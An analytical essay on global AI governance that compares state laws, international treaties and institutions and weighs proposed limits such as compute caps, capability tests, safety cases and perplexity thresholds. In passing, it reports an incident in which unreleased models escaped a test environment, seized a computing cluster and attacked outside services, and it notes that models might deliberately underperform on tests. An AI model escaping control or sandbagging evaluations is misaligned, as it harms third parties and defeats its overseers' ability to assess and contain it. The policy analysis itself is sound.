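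ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Donald Trump had warned them not to. Illinois followed in July with a law that Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes as part of a push for states to build a national framework in place of federal regulation. Congress could undo much of this by passing a draft bill, described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), that would override state laws on AI development for three years.

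The state laws show that lawmakers can design separate measures to fit together. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) points out that all three let a developer meet certain state duties by following a federal standard instead, if the federal requirement is substantially equivalent. Nobody had to create a central body for this. The arrangement still has little federal law to connect to, since Congress had not passed a comprehensive framework by September 2026.

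The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council opened the treaty for signature in 2024 to countries inside and outside Europe. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but they have some choice in how they address private companies. The treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Like the European and American laws, it does not limit how capable a model may become.

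### Panels, principles and standards

A 2025 General Assembly resolution created two United Nations bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue brings governments together to discuss it. Every member state can take part, which is rare in AI governance, but neither body can make binding rules. They might still matter a good deal, because governments that disagree about what AI can do are unlikely to agree on how to limit it.

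The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and G20 leaders soon committed to a version of them. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, though the United States was not a member at the time. In 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. A company that ignores any of these texts risks little more than embarrassment. The texts do have some influence on lawmakers, who can borrow their definitions instead of writing new ones.

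### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, with headquarters in Shanghai. China offers membership to any sovereign state, whatever its political system. The organisation's main purpose is to give poorer countries better access to AI.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with fourteen other AI instruments and institutions. They read the public documents for each and scored its emphasis on several aims at 0, 0.5 or 1. Then they added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. They call the result orientation, and it runs from −2 to +3. They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined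 membership. Some of their scores are below.

| Instrument or body | Who may join | Orientation | Machinery in place (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | −1.5 | 4 |
| G7 code and principles | States that share its values | −1.5 | 3 |
| OECD principles | States with the required capability | −1.0 | 4 |
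| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| China's 2023 AI governance initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1 |
| WAICO | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill an empty position, since no established body combines a development agenda with open membership and no values test. Their own scores suggest that the position is less empty than they claim. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state and scores +1.0, only half a point below China's 2023 initiative, which they place in that position. Their formula also subtracts safety from development, so a body that stressed both could get the same score as one that stressed neither. And they had only a founding statement for WAICO, while several of the others have detailed legal texts.

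The finding about machinery is better supported. As of June 2026, WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had specified who would pay for it or how members would make decisions, and it imposed no binding obligations. Guey and colleagues think it will most likely become a place where developing countries agree on a common position to take to larger forums. That could be useful to them, since none of the eight Western bodies in the comparison puts development at the centre of its work. But WAICO, as China has described it, would offer access to AI without limiting what its members may build.

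### How the institutions relate to one another

Political scientists have only recently begun to study these bodies as a group. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) complained that their field had paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging structure of global regulation. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith proposed describing that structure by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and assembled a dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024.

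Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg produced the largest mapping in 2025, coding more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, they found no hierarchy among the institutions, a heavy concentration in Europe and little specialisation. The mapping covers how the institutions relate but not what they value, and it ends too early to include the newest ones.

The lack of hierarchy is expected in a regime complex. The concentration of rule-makers in Europe is more troubling, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. European rules can still reach those companies through the European market, but not through their home governments.

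Because the institutions specialise little, many of them do roughly the same job. If one failed, others might be able to take over. But the overlap also suggests that they may not divide the work among themselves. For example, a hundred bodies may publish similar principles while none of them checks a training run.

### What a central body would gain and lose

Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties to examine whether one institution should replace some of this overlap. They found that a central body would have more power and lower costs, but would be slower to set up and more likely to break down, and that much else would depend on its design.

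The argument that a single central institution would have more power draws on the example of trade. Countries apply common trade rules far more consistently than they did before the World Trade Organization (WTO) existed. The WTO is now so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no equivalent institution, which helps to explain why the conflict over hydrofluorocarbons lasted so long. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, encouraged the use of these greenhouse gases from 1987, and governments resolved the conflict only with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which countries are phasing in over many years.

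That episode is weaker evidence for centralisation than it first appears. The ozone treaty was extremely effective on its own subject, and its members eventually amended it to correct the side effect. A strict treaty on a single subject can therefore work, provided somebody has the authority to deal with the damage it causes in other policy areas.

Another argument is that taking part in many separate bodies requires a lot of money and staff. Hundreds of environmental agreements, many of them overlapping, each have their own meetings and reporting duties. Rich states can send delegates to all of them, while poor states and charities cannot. In AI, the separate bodies also compete with each other and with companies for the same few machine-learning experts.

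Large negotiations, however, can take years. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26% after eight months of talks. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. Talks on an AI agreement that opened in December 2026 would end in August 2027 if they took as long as those in 1947, or in July 2034 if they took as long as the Uruguay Round. July 2034 is later than every median forecast by members of the AI Futures Project for when AI will fully automate software engineering.

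The tariff comparison somewhat exaggerates how much adding countries slows negotiations, because negotiators in the Uruguay Round also had to settle services, farm subsidies and intellectual property, and they created the WTO. An AI agreement that began with the United States and China would need fewer signatures than even the 1947 round, but it could still take a long time. Cihon and colleagues note that talks on a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

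A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and companies had undue influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Old institutions are hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its rule-making in the 1990s. And if a flagship AI institution failed in public, governments might not want to try again for years, whereas a patchwork fails completely only if all its parts fail together. But a patchwork has its own lobbying problem, because a powerful company or state can afford to send people to every forum and its weaker opponents can't.

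Treaty-makers also have to trade the number of members against the strictness of the rules. The standard example is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Its negotiators expected the US Senate to reject strong legal obligations, so they settled for pledges and reviews that a president could accept without the Senate. The agreement was therefore weaker for every other country too, and the United States left anyway. A smaller group can sometimes do better. Some scholars credit the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a US-led group outside the UN climate talks, with obtaining at least non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

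This trade-off may be less severe for AI than for climate, because every country emits greenhouse gases but only a few states can train a frontier model. A strict treaty among all of those few states could cover most of the danger. Cihon and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which they call critical-mass. Such a treaty would not help if those states were the least willing to join, and Cihon and colleagues warn that the leading AI powers have resisted global rules on landmines and cyberwarfare.

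A patchwork of institutions encourages forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to whichever institution suits one's interests. When developing countries raised intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body, rich countries moved the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite the developing countries' protests. Forum shopping can also break a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines gave up on the UN's conventional-weapons talks and got a ban through a separate treaty signed in Ottawa. But powerful states usually gain the most from it, and in AI those are the states whose companies most need limits.

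A patchwork of separate measures could still become coordinated over time. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many regional and sectoral treaties grew together into the WTO, although it took decades. Cihon and colleagues proposed watching AI institutions for conflicts between their rules, efforts to coordinate and signs that they are filling gaps. By late 2026 there was some coordination, with the American state laws as the best example, but gaps remained. International law did not clearly cover highly capable general AI in 2020, and since then governments have added principles, panels and a human-rights treaty without agreeing on any binding limit for frontier training.

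### Networks and regime complexes

Defenders of the patchwork think this record shows a young system, not a failed one. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. They want institutions that can adapt, because AI changes fast and in ways that surprise even its developers. They also doubt that one body could deal well with everything from bias to biological weapons.

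Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model. Data can travel across it by many routes, so the failure of one route rarely stops the traffic. Similarly, many forums working on AI would make up for each other's failures, and their different approaches would be natural experiments, some successful and others not. The internet also has no central governing body. A loose collection of engineers, companies and other groups maintains its standards, with limited involvement from governments. Kerry took part in the reform that made one of these groups, the organisation that manages domain names, independent of the US government. Kerry and colleagues conclude from this history that such self-organisation can last. They admit that it also let harmful information spread and left security holes that engineers had to repair later.

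The analogy fails because the incentives differ. A network operator that ignores the internet's protocols cuts itself off, so nobody needs to punish it, whereas a developer that ignores a safety limit keeps its customers and may overtake its rivals. Loose cooperation works well for rules that everybody wants to follow once others do, but capability limits are probably not such rules, at least for developers that think the danger is slight. Kerry and colleagues nearly concede this for military AI, where they say no broader consensus is possible until the United States and China agree.

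A similar defence appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gives three reasons to prefer several institutions:

- AI governance needs progress on several fronts simultaneously, so a division of labour makes sense.
- Membership can vary with the subject. Some questions need every state, others a small group with the relevant technology, and others a seat for companies.
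- Governments can begin with declarations and voluntary norms while treaties, which take years to negotiate and ratify, are out of reach.

The Carnegie Endowment also names two drawbacks. When nobody is in charge, institutions can duplicate each other's work, leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments to account. And a state that dislikes the existing institutions can found a rival one. China announced WAICO sixteen months after this warning, and Guey and colleagues interpret it partly as a challenge to the Western clubs.

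Carnegie's regime complex would have four jobs: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security, including against any threat to human existence. Governments have started on the first three through the UN's scientific panel, the OECD and G7 principles, and China's plan for WAICO. For collective security against frontier AI, they have issued summit declarations and set up a network of national safety institutes, which study the danger but have no power to stop it. Collective security lags because governments lose little by joining a scientific panel but may lose a great deal by accepting limits. A system that grows from voluntary steps will therefore tend to leave limits until last.

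### Resilience and institutional reform

Another group of writers doubts that controlling developers should be the main aim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation built on the view that AI is transformative but that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They group people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects on the world. In their account, many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics take the potential seriously but underestimate the bottlenecks, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and procedures do the reverse.

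Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug. They agree with the sceptic that slow trials are an obstacle, but ask whether trials could be made faster without becoming less safe. They would ask the same of other institutions, which they think provide stability but need serious reform.

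Supporters of separate measures favour a broad range of safety defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and if that is right, any safeguard that depends on controlling every developer will eventually fail. Secure software, for example, helps protect a hospital from an AI attack no matter who built the AI. A government can pay for that security without other countries' agreement, and attackers cannot evade it by moving abroad.

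This is the best argument for separate measures, since it removes the main reason for thinking they fail. It has two weaknesses. The first is that regulations, professional caution and the time organisations need to adapt slow the use of AI in places like drug companies, but would not slow a criminal or a model that has escaped its developer. Attackers do face some obstacles, such as the practical difficulty of making a pathogen, so defenders would have some time, though perhaps less than the slow spread of useful AI suggests. The second is that recovery requires survivors who are still in charge, so resilience offers much more against cyberattacks than against permanent loss of control.

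Kapoor and colleagues would dispute how near that danger is. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests because the results concern particular agents and the field is changing quickly. If they are right, governments have time to reform institutions one by one, but if they are wrong, governments will find out at about the moment they need that time.

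The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, starts from similar uncertainty and asks what the United States could do that would be worthwhile either way. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. To qualify, a measure has to focus on serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never appear. It must not systematically disadvantage more careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. IFP found 23 measures that it thinks qualify.

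| Aim | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish information on how far AI is automating their research |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for rapid gains in capability |
| Verification technology | 6 | One fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defences against cyberattacks and disease |
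| A longer American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chip-making equipment |
| Options for international cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

The condition about careful companies and countries addresses leakage by excluding measures that would hand the lead to somebody less careful. Several of the other measures would make a global strategy easier to build. For example, governments cannot verify an agreement until the technology to do so exists, and one country can develop that technology without waiting for the rest. The choice between separate measures and a global strategy is therefore less sharp, because some separate measures are early stages of a global strategy.

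The list also has two aims that can conflict. Seven of the measures would lengthen America's lead over foreign competitors, and two would prepare for cooperation. IFP reasons that a lead gives the United States time and leverage. But China's government might reasonably see export controls as part of a race and become less willing to discuss joint guidelines. A measure's value across many possible futures therefore depends partly on whether it makes some of them less likely.

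### Where experiment and redundancy help

Experiments help when people can observe the results and change course. Under the AI Act, companies will discover which duties are expensive and which are pointless, and other countries can copy the useful ones. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts this view of the Act, as one of several approaches that governments can learn from, with the more common hope that it will become the world's standard. American states can also learn from each other, and Illinois has already borrowed from California and New York.

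Rare disasters are much harder to learn from. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and a law halves it. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% with the law and about 82% without it. A country that passed the law and then went ten years without a catastrophe would therefore know almost nothing about whether the law had worked. Regulators can study near misses and incident reports instead, which is a good reason to require such reports, but only if the worst failures resemble the small ones.

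Redundancy has a similar limit, which depends on where the safeguards overlap. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each safeguard independently halves the risk from the developer it covers. Three of the developers have three safeguards each, which lowers the risk from each to 1.25%, and the fourth has none. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9875<sup>3</sup> × 0.9, or 13.3%, and most of it comes from the fourth developer. Giving each of the first three developers another safeguard would lower the total to 11.7%, while giving the fourth developer a single safeguard would lower it to 8.5%.

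The existing patchwork tends to add safeguards where some already exist. A large American developer that sells in Europe may have to satisfy the EU, California, New York and Illinois, while a government project with no customers may not have to satisfy any of them. Chinese companies face strict, binding rules on generative AI, but the Carnegie Endowment found that the main purpose of those rules was to control information. Filtering political content does not stop a model from escaping its developer.

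An incident in July 2026 showed both the strengths and the limits of separate measures. IFP reports that several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI model host Hugging Face. The world recovered, and other developers could learn from what happened. Stronger defences at the attacked companies would have helped regardless of who had built the models. But the AI Act barely covers models before release. If a much more capable system had escaped, the world might not have been able to recover and learn from it.

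Separate measures therefore work best against harms that are frequent, visible and limited, such as fraud, discrimination and most cyberattacks, which are also most of the harms that AI does now. A world body would add delay and little protection against these harms, and Kerry and colleagues are right to leave much of the work to national governments. Separate measures are weakest where a single developer that none of them covers could cause the whole harm.

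### When a central body is worse than none

Defenders of separate measures reply that even where a patchwork leaves gaps, the central institution governments would actually create might not fill them. It might have a vague mandate, a veto for every major power and too little money, because governments would not all sign otherwise. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective one might survive for decades, and governments could reject stricter proposals by saying that an institution for the purpose already existed.

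They add that the structure of institutions may not be the problem. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are powerful, but they had the support of the United States and may only have turned American power into an institution. A central AI body without the support of the leading AI states would use up diplomats' time and change very little.

These are good arguments against founding a global AI agency in a hurry. They are weaker against an integrated strategy, which could consist of two governments agreeing to a common limit and inspecting each other, with no agency to capture. Members can also make an agreement less brittle by having it expire unless they renew it, starting with a few subjects and adding others, or setting dates for renegotiation. But a state that knows an agreement will lapse in three years may prepare to race once it does.

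The danger of locking in a bad design also has to be weighed against the danger of waiting. Kerry and colleagues expect that governments will need time before they are ready to agree on some AI issues, and in 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the patchwork to see whether it would organise itself. That advice was sensible for anyone who expected to have decades. The trade system had 47 years between the first tariff round and the founding of the WTO, so its members had time to make many mistakes along the way.

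## What an agreement would limit

Governments that wanted a common strategy would still have to decide what it forbids. Existing drafts range from a halt on large training runs to rules about how companies operate. They differ partly because nobody can measure danger directly, so each limit applies to something easier to measure, such as chips, test scores or how accurately a model predicts text. A developer that wants to get around a limit will look for ways to make progress that the measurement does not capture.

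### The main drafts

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 is among the strictest. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. These restrictions would begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and last until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that these limits would be technically sufficient if adopted at once, but that the political will was missing, so they drafted a version that governments could introduce in stages.

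Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a slowdown in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says the plan depends on joint regulation with China. In the story, several leaps in capability alarm the American government, but it believes that China would carry on if America slowed down alone. A podcast episode, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the resulting deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, an extreme form of recursive self-improvement. Development continues at a pace meant to leave time to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

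The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published a broader proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. States would first agree on shared objectives and principles, then address the most urgent problems in separate protocols. For safety, the proposal sorts AI into tiers by risk and reserves the riskiest permitted work for a joint laboratory. Its other two aims are for states to share AI's benefits and to make legitimate decisions about its future. The same structure, a general convention with specific protocols, produced both the successful Montreal Protocol and the largely symbolic Kyoto Protocol.

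The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that companies can report and outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran a required test even when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. But a company might follow every required step and still build something dangerous.

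Campaigners and the magazine *Persuasion* have called for a treaty banning superintelligence. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases its case for a ban on the expectation that everyone would otherwise die.

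These proposals differ most in practice when governments cannot agree on the next step. The halt then continues under Scher and colleagues' draft, while a system of audits still allows a company that passes to keep building.

### What somebody would have to measure

The proposals use five kinds of limit, often together. The least familiar is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

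| Limit | What is measured | Who could measure it | How it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an outcome | Whether a system is superintelligent | Nobody, reliably, before it exists | The evidence comes too late |
| Compute cap | Total FLOP used in training | Data-centre operators and inspectors | Better methods get more out of each FLOP |
| Capability threshold | Performance on dangerous tasks | Developers, safety institutes, outside testers | Tests bring out less than the model can do |
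| Required safety case | Strength of the argument that a system is safe | A regulator or independent reviewers | The argument overlooks a way to fail |
| Joint project | Whether anyone does the reserved work elsewhere | Member states | A covert project, or theft from the laboratory |

A ban on superintelligence is easy to explain but very hard to apply. An AI that is far better than people at every intellectual task except one is not superintelligent by the usual definition, but it could still be extremely dangerous. And if a company is one training run away from superintelligence, inspectors have nothing to test yet. The ban therefore states the agreement's purpose, but enforcement has to rely on another limit. In Scher and colleagues' draft, superintelligence is the reason for the agreement, but the rule companies would have to follow limits the size of their training runs.

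Plan A's ban on intelligence explosions applies to a process that begins before the disaster. One might measure how much faster AI research goes when AI does it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to track in 2027 what share of the work of developing new models is done by AI, and thinks this deserves as much attention as the usual performance scores. Companies have the best data on this share, but it is hard to define. If an engineer types one sentence and a model then designs the experiment, writes the code and interprets the results, the company could reasonably report almost any figure.

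### The arithmetic of a compute cap

Compute is much easier to measure. Take a thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a round figure for a modern AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation. Together they perform 1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, so they reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

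The table applies the same assumptions to the two limits in Scher and colleagues' draft and to two legal thresholds. A developer that exceeded a legal threshold would have duties but could still train. The legal figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's position.

| Size of training run | What the figure is for | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
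|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Monitoring begins in Scher and colleagues' draft | 10 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Training ban in the same draft | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Threshold Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 | 10,000 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Threshold Anthropic supported earlier, with California's law | 100,000 |

Scher and colleagues set their cap low because nobody knows what size of training run would produce dangerous AI, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous. In late 2025, the training compute of several models near the frontier was only slightly above the cap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

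A fixed cap on compute weakens as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would be 6 × 6 = 36 times as efficient in two years, so a permitted run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then match one of 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> today.

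After a year of sixfold efficiency gains, a training run at the 2025 draft's cap in late 2026 would be equivalent to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 2025 efficiency, more than was used to train gpt-oss-120B. The cap would therefore already allow models as capable as some it would have excluded a year earlier.

Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap, but they would have to divide it by six every year to keep permitted capability constant. After three years it would be 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is less than half the draft's current monitoring threshold. Five chips could perform that much computation in 27 days, so a rule that at first covered a few big data centres would have to cover anyone with a single AI server.

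The other response is to slow the improvement in algorithms, which is why some drafts also restrict research. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run at the 10<sup>24</sup> cap will match a run 100 times larger today (10<sup>26</sup>) after ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years. With g at 6, that takes about 2.6 years. If research restrictions cut g to 1.5, it takes more than 11 years. Restrictions that only slow research could therefore make a cap last several times longer, but they could not make it permanent.

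The sixfold figure is an estimate of past progress, and the future rate could be higher or lower. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research.

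A cap also has to cover the right compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different training techniques give different amounts of capability for the same compute. Its main example is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through hard problems at length. A cap on pre-training alone would miss it. If the cap covered both stages, negotiators would still have to decide whether to include the compute used for a larger model when a developer distills a smaller one from its outputs.

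### Anthropic's compute figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), was unusually direct evidence that training compute was not a reliable guide to capability. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in capability, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

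According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could miss quite capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment, outside the regulations. McCandlish expected the lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. Companies rarely volunteer for rules they expect to affect them most, but Anthropic would still have far less to lose from reporting duties than from a ban.

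Some readers thought the disclosure weakened the case for any agreement based on compute. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for most such proposals. Plan A, for instance, would publish algorithmic research on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use it. If frontier training needs fewer chips than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but not all, so the largest ones may well have used more.

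This is a much bigger problem for high thresholds than for low ones. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would escape a rule that starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, but it would use ten times the compute that Scher and colleagues' cap allows. However, the low cap also forbids a great many models that are nowhere near the frontier.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Testing what a model can do avoids the problem of efficiency, because a dangerous model fails the test however little it cost to build. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much access raises their success rate.

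Suppose 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 25% with it. With 40 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 16 points, so the model might not have helped at all. With 200 people in each group, the margin falls to about 7 points, but the testers have to recruit 400 people. If an agreement set the limit at, for example, a 10-point improvement, a company and a regulator could look at the same trial and disagree in good faith about whether the model had crossed it.

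Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. A model may do better once users give it tools or clever instructions that the testers did not try, or it might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Developers also have to train a model at least partly before anyone can test it, and by then it could be stolen or escape. With a compute cap, an inspector can stop a training run that exceeds the limit before it finishes.

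Developers' current risk thresholds would be a poor basis for a treaty. *Risk Tiers*, from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that determine in advance which safeguards a system needs. It found that organisations had developed different and sometimes incompatible versions. This variety allowed experimentation but made the overall level of risk hard to see. A treaty that imposed duties on "high-risk" models without a common scale would in effect let each company choose its own duties. CIGI's tiers would also need a common scale before they could be used to decide which work belonged in a joint laboratory.

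A required safety case makes the developer show that its model is safe, so regulators don't have to prove that it is dangerous. This suits a technology that produces surprises, because the rule doesn't have to list every danger in advance. But reviewers need some way to judge the developer's argument. They can do this fairly well for a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. If they are right, an honest reviewer would reject every safety case for superintelligence, and the requirement would amount to a ban until the science improved. A reviewer under pressure to approve something would provide much less protection.

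### A joint laboratory

In a joint project, several countries do the most dangerous permitted work together and forbid it everywhere else. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy propose a laboratory for such a project in a paper for CIGI. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes the paper as a design framework for use if countries choose ambitious forms of cooperation on AI safety and security.

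A joint laboratory is attractive because its members have nobody to race. Their scientists work in the same building, so each government can learn directly what the others know, and none gains by skipping a test. The laboratory could also do useful work that a halt would prevent, such as studying alignment on the models where that research matters most.

But the laboratory removes the race between its members only if they actually stop the same work at home. Scientists who return from it will take know-how with them, and a member that planned to leave could use its years there as training for a covert project. Theft is another danger, since the laboratory would hold the most capable models in the world. A joint project might also reach superintelligence sooner than its members would separately, because it pools their best researchers and chips. It therefore needs its own limit on what it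 may build, and setting that limit raises most of the same difficulties with caps, tests and safety cases.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI proposed another measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let p be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For example, if a model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.08)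 ÷ 2 = 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible score.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. In Pachocki's version, which Kaplan describes in more detail, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The scheme combines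 a capability threshold with something like a safety case, but it relies on each company's own commitment.

The main advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that perplexity also reflects better pre-training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. All were measured on the same unseen text from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If a limit had been set 0.05 below the best model's log perplexity, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one. A perplexity limit would therefore start to bind much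 sooner after the acceleration, whatever caused it, while a compute cap would be reached sooner only to the extent that the acceleration came from larger runs.

The acceleration might be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of unseen text.

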